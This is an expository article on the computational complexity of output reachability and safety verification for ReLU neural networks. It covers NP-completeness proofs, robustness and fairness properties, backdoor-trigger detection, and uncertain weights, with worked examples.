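# Output reachability for neural networks and its NP-completeness

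## What is output reachability, and what would NP-completeness mean?

Output reachability is the problem of deciding whether a neural network with fixed weights produces a given kind of output for at least one permitted input. People usually hope the answer is no. For example, the outputs might be dangerous ones, such as a command to speed up when an obstacle is near. If no permitted input produces them, the network has a safety guarantee. If some input does, the network has a bug that needs fixing. The problem belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of a system for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried.

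The central theorem is that output reachability is NP-complete for feedforward networks with the common ReLU activation function. Roughly, this means that a proposed yes answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017, as did Ruan and colleagues in 2018. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both proofs and gave a sound one. The theorem matters beyond standalone feedforward networks because these networks are also parts of larger models, especially transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

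### The network

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Numbers pass through it once, from the first layer to the last, without loops. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines a layer by a matrix of weights $A$, a vector of biases $b$ and an activation function $f$. The layer turns an input vector $x$ into $f(Ax+b)$. For a single node $i$ this means

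$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The node multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds its bias and applies $f$. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so a network with $\ell$ layers computes

$$N(x) = f^{(\ell)}\big(A^{(\ell)}\cdots f^{(1)}(A^{(1)}x+b^{(1)})\cdots+b^{(\ell)}\big).$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function $\max(0,x)$. A ReLU node is active when its weighted sum plus bias is zero or more. An active node outputs that number unchanged, and an inactive node outputs 0. The graph of ReLU has two straight pieces that meet at zero, which makes it the simplest interesting case of a piecewise linear function, one built from finitely many straight pieces.

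The bends make reachability hard. If every node used the identity function $f(x)=x$, the layers would reduce to a single matrix and bias vector. Reachability would then be a linear program, a system of linear inequalities over real variables, which algorithms can solve quickly. ReLU networks usually use the identity function only in the output layer, so that outputs can be negative.

Weights and biases are rational numbers, meaning fractions of whole numbers, because an algorithm has to read the network and most real numbers have no finite written form. The inputs may be any real numbers, and the arithmetic is exact.

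One of Bollig's examples is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU nodes in a hidden layer and one identity node at the end, with all biases zero:

$$N(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The hidden layer's weight matrix has the rows $(1,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the output layer's has the single row $(1,1,-1)$. The network computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$. The terms $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ always equal $x_2$; for example, when $x_2=-3$ they give $0-3=-3$. The remaining term, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, adds $x_1-x_2$ when $x_1$ is larger and adds nothing otherwise. On the input $(0.8, 0.3)$, the hidden nodes output 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the network outputs 0.8.

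### The question, stated exactly

To pose a reachability question one needs a network $N$ with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, an input specification $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ and an output specification $\varphi_{\text{out}}$. A specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold together. Each has the form $c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n\le b$, with rational numbers for the $c_i$ and $b$. Reversing the signs turns "at most" into "at least", and a pair of inequalities expresses an equation. Sälzer and Lange call the resulting problem REACH:

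*Given $N$, $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ and $\varphi_{\text{out}}$, is there a vector $x\in\mathbb{R}^n$ such that $x$ satisfies $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ and $N(x)$ satisfies $\varphi_{\text{out}}$?*

If both inputs to the max network range from 0 to 1, the input specification consists of four inequalities that together describe the unit square. The output 0.8 is reachable because the input $(0.8, 0.3)$ produces it. No input in the square produces an output of at least 1.5, since the network outputs the larger of its two inputs and neither exceeds 1.

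The question was easy to answer for the max network because we knew beforehand what it computes. Usually we don't. Bollig also gives a second network of exactly the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13 and an output bias of 0.07. It outputs 3.049 on the input $(3,2)$, 9.026 on $(4,9)$ and 92.79 on $(4,93)$. On the unit square, an output of at least 1.1 is reachable, since the input $(1,0)$ gives about 1.148. Someone who had tried only the first three inputs might have expected outputs on the unit square to stay near 1 or below, because those three outputs are all near the maximum of their inputs.

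This network also cannot produce an output of at least 1.5, but for a different reason. All three of its output weights are positive, which makes the function convex, and a convex function on a square is largest at a corner. The corner values are 0.07, 1.062, 1.067 and 1.148, all below 1.5. This shortcut depends on the signs of the weights, and even where it applies, the number of corners to check grows exponentially with the dimension. A box in 100 dimensions has $2^{100}$ corners. A method that works for every ReLU network has to consider which nodes are active, and the number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

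The inequalities in a specification must all hold, so the inputs or outputs that satisfy them form a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A specification can require a value to be between 0 and 1, but it cannot require the value to be either 0 or 1, because a convex region that contains both also contains 0.5. Someone interested in two separate regions of outputs can ask two reachability questions.

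To verify that a network is safe, we describe the forbidden outputs in $\varphi_{\text{out}}$ and check that no permitted input produces one. This holds exactly when the answer to REACH is no. Other requirements, such as that a small change to an image should not change its label, translate into similar questions.

In ordinary software, reachability is the question of whether a program that starts in a permitted state can ever arrive in an error state. This can be hard to answer because the path may be long. For example, a loop may run a million times before the error occurs. A feedforward network takes the same number of steps on every input, one per layer. Sälzer and Lange attribute the difficulty for networks to the size of the input space. Running the network on one input is quick, but there is a continuum of inputs to account for. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each of 100 input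 variables has $10^{100}$ points, and the input that matters may lie between them.

### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Its basic object is the decision problem, a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances. REACH is a decision problem, and one of its instances consists of the max network, the unit square and the requirement $y\ge 1.5$.

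The size of an instance is the number of bits needed to write it down. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) adds up the bits of every weight and bias. The weight 0.33, or 33/100, takes 14 bits: six binary digits and a sign for 33, and seven digits for 100. Binary notation is compact, so a weight of one million adds only about twenty bits to the size of a network. An algorithm that counts up to a million because of that weight is therefore slow relative to the network's size.

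An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on instances of size $n$ grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant $k$. P is the class of decision problems that have such an algorithm, and it includes linear programming. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow, since $n^{50}$ is a polynomial, but exponential running times eventually grow much faster than any polynomial. For $n=100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

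NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers can be *checked* in polynomial time with a suitable piece of data, called the witness. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). No known method is much faster than trying all groups of 300, and there are far too many to try. But if someone provides a list of 300 such people as the witness, checking it takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem in polynomial time can check an answer by ignoring the witness and solving the problem again.

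coNP is the class of problems whose *no* answers have witnesses that can be checked quickly. Verification is a problem of this kind. A single input is enough to refute the claim that a network is safe on a certain region, as $(1,0)$ refuted the guess that Bollig's second network stays below 1.1. Confirming such a claim requires accounting for all inputs in the region, and it is unknown whether every true safety claim has a proof of polynomial size. Bollig states that, for a somewhat richer specification language, questions about ReLU networks of the form "is there an input such that …" are NP-complete, and questions of the form "is it true for all inputs that …" are coNP-complete. If true "for all" statements always had short, easily checked proofs, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

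### Reductions and 3SAT

Complexity theorists show that a problem is hard by comparing it with other problems, because there are infinitely many algorithms and they can't rule out each one separately. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Given a fast algorithm for B, one can then solve A quickly by translating the instance and running the algorithm on the result. So B is at least as hard as A, apart from the polynomial time needed for the translation. To prove that REACH is hard, one therefore has to translate a problem already known to be hard into REACH. Translating REACH into another hard problem would not prove this, since easy problems also reduce to hard ones.

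A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a reduction to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Reductions can be chained, so a single reduction from a known NP-complete problem is enough to prove that a problem is NP-hard.

The usual starting point is 3SAT. An instance is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false. It consists of clauses, each of which contains three literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. All the clauses must hold together. Here is a small formula with four variables and three clauses:

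$$(X_1\vee\neg X_2\vee X_4)\wedge(\neg X_1\vee X_3\vee X_4)\wedge(X_2\vee\neg X_3\vee\neg X_4).$$

Setting $X_2$ and $X_4$ to true makes the formula true, whatever the values of $X_1$ and $X_3$. Each clause excludes two of the sixteen possible assignments, and no assignment is excluded twice, so ten remain. Some formulas cannot be satisfied. With three variables, there are eight ways to place the negations in a clause, and a formula that contains all eight of those clauses excludes all eight assignments. A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ assignments, but checking one takes only a single pass through the formula, so 3SAT is in NP.

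3SAT resembles REACH. Both problems involve finding values for variables that meet every requirement on a list, and in both it is easy to test a candidate but hard to be sure that none exists. However, a 3SAT variable has only two possible values, while a network input has infinitely many. Linear programming shows that having infinitely many values need not make a problem harder, so the resemblance alone does not show that REACH is as hard as 3SAT. The proof of NP-hardness has to make a network with real inputs behave like a formula over true and false.

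### What the theorem would rule out

According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to 3SAT, meaning that they all reduce to one another. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. REACH is one of these problems because it is NP-complete, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm if P = NP, but not if P and NP are different classes.

In early December 2026, it was still unknown which of these holds. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that P versus NP is the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Fortnow still believed that P and NP differ and that no proof will come in Fortnow's lifetime "by man or machine". Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* also described the question as open that day. It reported that in late November Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved that two classes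 called VP and VNP differ, which is an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Many experts had regarded the algebraic result as a step towards proving that conjecture, but it does not settle P versus NP.

Many researchers had made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it. The exponent $o(n)$ grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$, so the running time is eventually far below $2^n$, though the algorithm is still not polynomial-time. NP-hardness implies only that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and only if P differs from NP. Textbooks and papers often gloss "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time", but the definition never meant that, and the claim is now known to be false for 3SAT, measured by its number of variables.

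The same episode shows that a theorem about growth may imply little about any input people will ever encounter. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis, with its own algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that this algorithm simply tries all assignments until formulas reach at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicted that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in practical satisfiability programs.

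Hardness results also describe growth, so the same caution applies to them. The NP-hardness of REACH concerns a whole class of networks of unbounded size. If P differs from NP, then for every correct algorithm and every polynomial, there are instances on which the algorithm's running time exceeds that polynomial in the instance's size. These instances may be common or rare. They may resemble trained networks, or they may resemble the instances produced by a reduction from 3SAT, which are logical formulas encoded as reachability problems.

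The theorem implies nothing about any one fixed network. For a single network and a single pair of specifications, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer immediately. Finding out which program is correct may take a minute or a century, but complexity classes do not measure that. The max network, for example, is an instance of an NP-complete problem, yet one line of reasoning settled it. Nor does a verifier running for a week on a particular network show that NP-completeness is the cause, since the verifier may be a poor one for that network.

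Experience with other NP-complete problems gives some reason for hope. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow writes that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. He recommends treating NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, not as a reason to give up, as an older generation did. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he adds that people rarely meet an instance they cannot solve unless they look for hard ones. These tools would keep working even if P differs from NP, and P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

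It is less certain that neural networks will be as easy to handle in practice as the formulas engineers give to satisfiability solvers. Sälzer and Lange wrote in 2022 that no known algorithm for REACH scaled to the large networks typical of real applications, which they did not find surprising for an NP-complete problem. But NP-completeness does not determine whether these algorithms will fail on a particular network.

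## Which safety questions are output reachability in another form?

No list of linear inequalities describes all pictures of a speed-limit sign, so nobody can directly check that a network recognises every one. Engineers often settle for a narrower requirement called local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to a particular picture and every picture very close to it. Local robustness and many other requirements translate easily into REACH. A few security questions do not, and they are probably harder.

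### Local robustness

A classifier has one output node per class, and its label for an input is the class with the highest score. Suppose a network puts the input $\bar x$ in class $j$. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls the network locally robust at $\bar x$ if every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $\bar x$ also belongs to class $j$. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, these inputs form a box, and the input specification is $\bar x_i-\varepsilon\le x_i\le \bar x_i+\varepsilon$ for every coordinate $i$. Robustness fails if another class $r$ scores at least as high as $j$ somewhere in the box, so the output specification is $y_j-y_r\le 0$.

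A specification cannot express "or", so with $k$ classes, each of the $k-1$ classes other than $j$ needs its own reachability question. The network is robust if the answer to all $k-1$ questions is no.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and three classes:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$
$$y_A=2h_1,\qquad y_B=h_1+3h_2,\qquad y_C=0.5.$$

The hidden nodes output 0.5 and 0.1 on the input $(0.8,0.3)$. The scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, so the label is A. For a radius of 0.1, the input specification is $0.7\le x_1\le 0.9$ and $0.2\le x_2\le 0.4$. There are two questions.

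- Can C catch up with A, so that $y_A-y_C\le 0$? No. Throughout the box $x_1-x_2$ is at least 0.3, so $y_A$ is at least 0.6.
- Can B catch up with A, so that $y_A-y_B\le 0$? Yes. On the input $(0.9,0.4)$ the hidden nodes output 0.5 and 0.3, and the scores are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.5.

A single yes is enough to show that the network is not robust at this radius. It is robust at any radius $\varepsilon$ below $1/30$, because close to $(0.8,0.3)$ both hidden nodes are active and $y_A-y_B=3-2x_1-4x_2$. This difference is 0.2 at the centre and drops by at most $6\varepsilon$ inside the box, so it stays positive. For larger networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, suggest finding the largest safe radius by binary search, with one verifier run per step.

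Separate machines can solve the separate questions. Katz and colleagues tried this on a network with 300 ReLU nodes from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They checked that no score changed by 0.03 or more within a radius of 0.018 around a given input. For one input, the proof took 747 seconds on one machine and 191 seconds on five. With the same network, radius and tolerance, the proof for another input took 38,161 seconds on one machine and 9,145 seconds on five.

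If distance instead means the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, ReLU nodes can calculate it, because $|v|=\mathrm{ReLU}(v)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, and the limit on the distance becomes one more linear inequality on the outputs. A Euclidean ball has a curved boundary, which finitely many linear inequalities can only approximate.

### From "some input" to "every input"

Checking that no forbidden output is reachable is REACH with the yes and no answers exchanged. Since REACH is NP-complete, this safety problem is coNP-complete. Exchanging the answers of any coNP problem gives a problem in NP, which reduces to REACH, and the same reduction takes the original problem to the safety problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for either REACH or the safety problem would give one for the other.

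Verification tools take queries in the form of REACH. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes VNN-LIB, the common file format in which users list linear constraints on inputs and outputs. The tool then answers SAT or UNSAT. Users normally enter the violation they want to rule out, so UNSAT means that no allowed input causes it.

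Local robustness is as hard as the complement of REACH, since Wurm proved that it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Translating robustness into REACH shows only that it is no harder. That left open whether it was easier, because its input region is always a box and its output condition always compares scores. A later paper, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), gives a quick way to see this hardness. For any 3SAT formula $\varphi$, it constructs a ReLU network $g_\varphi$ with outputs between 0 and 1. The network outputs 0 on every input if $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, and outputs 1 on some input made up only of zeros and ones if $\varphi$ is satisfiable.

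We can build a classifier with two classes, where the first always scores ½ and the second scores $g_\varphi(x)$. The box of radius ½ around $(½,\dots,½)$ contains every input of zeros and ones, so the first class scores highest throughout the box exactly when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. A fast robustness checker would therefore give a fast test for unsatisfiability.

### Specifications with "or" and "not"

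Asking a separate question for each alternative works for robustness, which needs one fewer question than there are classes. Other conditions can require far too many questions. For example, thirty clauses of the form "$p_i$ or $q_i$", all of which must hold, split into $2^{30}$ (about a billion) separate lists of inequalities.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that the splitting is unnecessary for any quantifier-free linear specification, meaning any condition on the outputs that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Their construction converts a network and such a condition into a new network with a single output, which can reach a value of at least 0 exactly when the original network can meet the condition. The size of the new network grows only linearly with the sizes of the original network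 and the condition.

The construction adds a few nodes for each part of the condition, and the value of the last one is at least 0 when that part holds. For the inequality $y_B\ge y_A$, the value is $y_B-y_A$. If two parts have values $u$ and $v$, the value for "both hold" is

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v),$$

which is 0 if neither $u$ nor $v$ is negative, and below 0 otherwise. For "at least one holds", one can use $\max(u,v)=v+\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)$. The two robustness questions above then become one, namely whether $\max(y_B-y_A,\;y_C-y_A)$ can be at least 0. On the input $(0.9,0.4)$ it is 0.4.

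Negation is harder to express, because the opposite of $u\ge 0$ is the strict inequality $u<0$. Isac and colleagues add an extra input $\varepsilon$, with $0<\varepsilon\le 1$, and write the negation as $-u-\varepsilon\ge 0$. If $u$ is negative, any small enough $\varepsilon$ satisfies this inequality, and if $u$ is not negative, none does. All the negations can share one extra input, because a value small enough for the negation that needs the smallest $\varepsilon$ also works for the rest.

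The published construction has a slip here. It has no rule for "or" and expresses "$p$ or $q$" as "not (not $p$ and not $q$)". Let $p$ be $y_1\ge0$ and $q$ be $y_2\ge0$, and suppose both outputs are −½, so that neither holds. With $\varepsilon=1$, the two inner negations wrongly get −½, their "and" gets −1, and the outer negation gets $1-1=0$, which counts as true. Using the maximum for "or" and negating only single inequalities fixes this. Every quantifier-free condition can be rewritten in this form at about the same length, so the theorem still holds. For ReLU networks, a more expressive specification language therefore does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

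### Comparing two runs of a network

Many requirements concern two inputs. For example, a lender's risk score should not fall when a risk factor rises and everything else stays the same. REACH can handle such requirements because two copies of a network can be treated as one larger feedforward network. The input specification makes the two inputs agree wherever they should, and the output specification describes the forbidden difference between the two outputs.

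Wurm applies this idea to three security and fairness properties and finds that all three are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Each property is in coNP because a single pair of inputs is enough to show a violation. Wurm uses the gadget $g_\varphi$ to prove that each is coNP-hard.

Non-interference means that the secret part of an input has no effect on the output. If the whole input is secret, the network has to be constant, and $g_\varphi$ is constant exactly when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable.

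The lender requires monotonicity, meaning that raising a given input never lowers the output. Wurm adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and takes the output to be $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_\varphi(z)-t)$. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0, so it is monotone. If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, some $z$ has $g_\varphi(z)=1$, and raising $t$ from 0 to 1 at that $z$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Counterfactual fairness means that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, never changes the label. Wurm lets $t$ be the attribute and compares each $t$ with $1-t$. The two-class network assigns different labels to $t=0$ and $t=1$ for some $z$ if and only if $\varphi$ is satisfiable.

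Existing verifiers can therefore check these properties, given software that duplicates the network and links the copies' inputs. Wurm warns that exact non-interference is rarely what people want from a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will usually fail the test, often by a negligible margin.

Other questions are also coNP-complete. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this for the question of whether two networks always give nearly equal outputs, which matters when replacing a network with a compressed version. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* shows it for the question of whether a network always gives different outputs for different inputs.

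Problems in the same complexity class can differ in how hard they are to solve in practice. Local and global robustness are both coNP-complete, but Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that their verifier could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes and global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. One reason is that global robustness requires any two nearby inputs in a region to get similar scores, so checking it takes two copies of the network. The other is that the small input box used for local robustness fixes many ReLU nodes as active or inactive, while the large region used for global robustness fixes few.

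### Backdoors and the order of quantifiers

An attacker who supplies training data can plant a backdoor. The network then behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixel values, and from then on it gives the label the attacker chose. To find out whether a network has a backdoor of this kind, one has to decide whether

$$\exists\,\tau\ \ \forall\,x:\quad N(x\text{ with the patch }\tau)\text{ has the target label}.$$

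The trigger question asks whether there exists a patch that works for all choices of the rest of the picture. If "for all" were replaced by "there exists", the patch and the rest of the picture would be two parts of one input, and the question would be an instance of REACH. But with "for all", a proposed trigger is not an NP witness, because checking it means solving a coNP-complete verification problem. Showing that no trigger exists looks even harder, since every candidate patch needs an input on which it fails. A patch of nine pixels with 256 possible values each allows $256^9$ candidates, about $4.7\times10^{21}$.

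The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by such alternations. Its first level consists of NP, for "there exists" questions, and coNP, for "for all" questions. The second level consists of $\Sigma_2^P$, for "there exists … such that for all …", and $\Pi_2^P$, for "for all … there exists …". Further levels allow more alternations. Most complexity theorists believe that all the levels differ, but proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

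Wurm proved that detecting a trigger is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for ReLU networks if the values in the patch come from a finite set, as pixel values do. The hardness proof starts from logical formulas of the form "there are values for $u$ such that, for all values of $v$, …". The patch encodes $u$ and the rest of the input encodes $v$. So no algorithm can reliably detect triggers using polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier and polynomial time for everything else, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a level just above NP and coNP.

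The proof does not work for triggers with arbitrary real values. A patch value of 0 or 1 encodes false or true, but ½ encodes neither, and an attacker could use it to avoid choosing a value of $u$. Detecting real-valued triggers is still in $\Sigma_2^P$, but it is not known whether it is as hard as detecting triggers restricted to 0 and 1. Wurm suggests that this gap may explain why search methods that treat pixel values as continuous sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. The idea is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment to test it.

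Reversing the quantifiers gives the problem of deciding whether every permitted input has some small change that alters its label. A network with this property is not robust at any permitted input. Wurm places this problem in $\Pi_2^P$, and its exact complexity is also open.

These upper bounds all rely on the same fact about ReLU nodes. If a node receives the sum $z$ and outputs $y$, then either $z\ge0$ and $y=z$, or $z\le0$ and $y=0$. Writing this condition for every node turns the network into a quantifier-free formula of linear inequalities, about as long as the network's description. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that when quantifiers are placed in front of such a formula, deciding the resulting statement is in the level of the polynomial hierarchy given by the number of alternating quantifier blocks. REACH has a single existential block, so it has short witnesses.

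### Uncertain weights and multiplication

Sontag's theorem applies only if the unknowns are added together or multiplied by constants. This is true when only the inputs are unknown, because the weights are then constants. But sometimes the weights are uncertain too, because cosmic rays and deliberate attacks can flip bits in the memory that stores them, and analogue chips reproduce every weight only approximately. An engineer may then want to know whether some weights within given intervals, together with some permitted input, produce a forbidden output.

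Both quantifiers are "there exists", so they don't alternate, but the unknowns now multiply one another. For example, two identity nodes in a row with weights $p$ and $q$ turn an input $x$ into $qpx$. If $p=2$ and $q=3$, the output is $6x$, which is linear in $x$. If the input is 1 and the weights are unknown, the output is $pq$, and the condition $pq=1$ describes a curve. Each additional layer can add another factor to the product.

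Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, written $\exists\mathbb R$, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP, and researchers generally expect it to be larger. The result holds even if every node computes the identity function. With fixed weights, reachability for such networks is a linear program, so the higher complexity comes from the uncertainty in the weights alone. Activation functions can also introduce products, and *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) shows that REACH is $\exists\mathbb R$-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation function.

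The proof reduces from a problem already known to be $\exists\mathbb R$-complete, in which the unknowns lie between ½ and 2 and every equation has the form $a+b=c$ or $ab=1$. Each unknown becomes the weight on an edge from an input fixed at 1, so that a node outputs its value. The output specification can then include each equation $a+b=c$ directly. For $ab=1$, the network uses another weight $q$ on two edges. The first runs from the fixed input to an output node, and the specification requires that output to equal $b$. The second multiplies $a$ by $q$, and the specification requires the product to be 1.

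Convolutional networks normally apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard if every weight occurs only once. Better hardware would not remove the difficulty, because the theorem still holds when the intervals shrink in proportion to any fixed power of $1/P$, where $P$ is the number of weights. Random noise is a different problem, because the weights are constants again once the noise has occurred.

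Verification tools cannot simply treat the weights as extra variables. Many complete verifiers rely on the constraints being linear once the set of active ReLU nodes is fixed, and products of unknowns are not linear. Repairing a network involves both difficulties, because it means finding new weights such that every permitted input gives an acceptable output. If the new weights may take any real values in a permitted region, Wurm places the problem in $\exists\forall\mathbb R$, the counterpart of $\Sigma_2^P$ for polynomial constraints, and conjectures that it is complete for that class.

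## Why is the problem in NP?

A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a witness that is short and quick to check. For REACH, the obvious witness is an input that produces the desired output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, proves membership in two sentences by running this input through the network and checking both specifications.

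Running the network is quick, but the input may not be short. It is a list of real numbers, and most real numbers have no finite written form. Even a fraction can have an enormous numerator and denominator. The length of an NP witness must be at most polynomial in the size of the instance, and Sälzer and Lange pointed out that Katz and colleagues gave no such bound. Without any bound, the argument does not even show that a search program would eventually confirm every yes answer.

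Rounding the input may not give a valid witness. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3 and the output has to be exactly 1. The input 0.333 gives 0.999, and no finite number of decimals gives exactly 1. The fraction 1/3 is a short witness here, but with other activation functions there may be no fraction that works. For example, a node that squares its input outputs 2 only on $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$, which are both irrational. Squaring also makes the network slow to run, because 40 squaring layers turn the input 2 into a number with about a trillion bits. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, note that reachability is $\exists\mathbb R$-hard for many common non-linear activation functions. For those functions it is not in NP unless NP = $\exists\mathbb R$, so a correct proof has to use something specific to ReLU.

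Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the claim itself. In the conference version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they wrote that they knew of no argument for the missing bound and avoided the problem by choosing a different witness. Katz and colleagues published an extended version of their own paper the same year. It repaired a separate flaw in the hardness proof but did not fill this gap.

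### Guessing the activation pattern

The new witness is an activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU node is active. It takes one bit per node, so it is always short enough to be a witness. The proof turns the pattern into the following linear program, where $u_i$ is the weighted sum plus bias at node $i$ and $y_i$ is the node's output.

1. Guess a bit for every ReLU node, 1 for active and 0 for inactive.
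2. Replace each active node by the identity, $y_i=u_i$, and each inactive node by the constant $y_i=0$.
3. Add an inequality that makes each choice consistent: $u_i\ge 0$ for an active node and $u_i\le 0$ for an inactive one.
4. Add the input and output specifications, and solve the resulting linear program.

To "guess" the witness usually means to receive it from someone else. The linear program has a variable for each input and node output, so it is only about as long as the network and the specifications together. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and Jiang (2022), in *Linear Programming and the Ellipsoid Method*, credits Khachiyan with the first algorithm that does so. The whole check therefore takes polynomial time.

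The check is correct in both directions. If the program has a solution, the inequalities in step 3 guarantee that each node behaves as the pattern specifies, so running the network on the input part of the solution produces the output part. Conversely, if some permitted input produces a desired output, we can run the network on that input and record which nodes are active. The program for that pattern then has a solution, consisting of the input and all the node outputs. This argument works even if the input can't be written down, because the witness contains only the pattern.

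Step 3 allows $u_i=0$ in both cases. This is harmless because the two pieces of ReLU, the identity and the constant 0, both give 0 there. A function that jumps at 0 would need a strict inequality on one side, and linear programs normally contain only non-strict ones. Sälzer and Lange's 2022 proof covers all piecewise linear functions. To handle strict inequalities, they add variables that measure the distance to the jump and use the linear program to check that this distance is not zero.

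If a specification contains "or", the witness can also record which alternative holds, so there is no need to build the "or" into the network.

### The max network, worked through

The network from the first example computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with three ReLU nodes:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2-h_3.$$

Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the question is whether the output can be at least 1.5. Three nodes have eight patterns. We write 110 for the pattern in which the first two nodes are active and the third is not. Its linear program is

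$$\begin{aligned}
&0\le x_1\le 1,\qquad 0\le x_2\le 1,\\
&x_1-x_2\ge 0,\qquad h_1=x_1-x_2,\\
&x_2\ge 0,\qquad h_2=x_2,\\
&-x_2\le 0,\qquad h_3=0,\\
&h_1+h_2-h_3\ge 1.5.
\end{aligned}$$

Substituting the node outputs into the last line gives $(x_1-x_2)+x_2\ge1.5$, or $x_1\ge 1.5$. This contradicts $x_1\le 1$, so the program has no solution.

In the pattern 010, the first node is inactive as well. The second line of constraints becomes

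$$x_1-x_2\le 0,\qquad h_1=0,$$

and the rest of the program stays the same. The last line now reduces to $x_2\ge1.5$, which contradicts $x_2\le 1$.

The other six patterns are possible only on the edge of the square where $x_2=0$, because in each of them the second node is inactive, the third node is active, or both. In 111, 101 and 100, the first node is active and the output is $x_1$, which is at most 1. In 011, 001 and 000, the first node is inactive, so $x_1\le x_2=0$ and the only possible input is $(0,0)$, where the output is 0. All eight programs are infeasible, so the answer is no.

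If we ask for an output of at least 0.8 instead, the program for 110 reduces to $0.8\le x_1\le 1$ and $0\le x_2\le x_1$. It has many solutions, so the three bits 110 are a complete witness for the yes answer.

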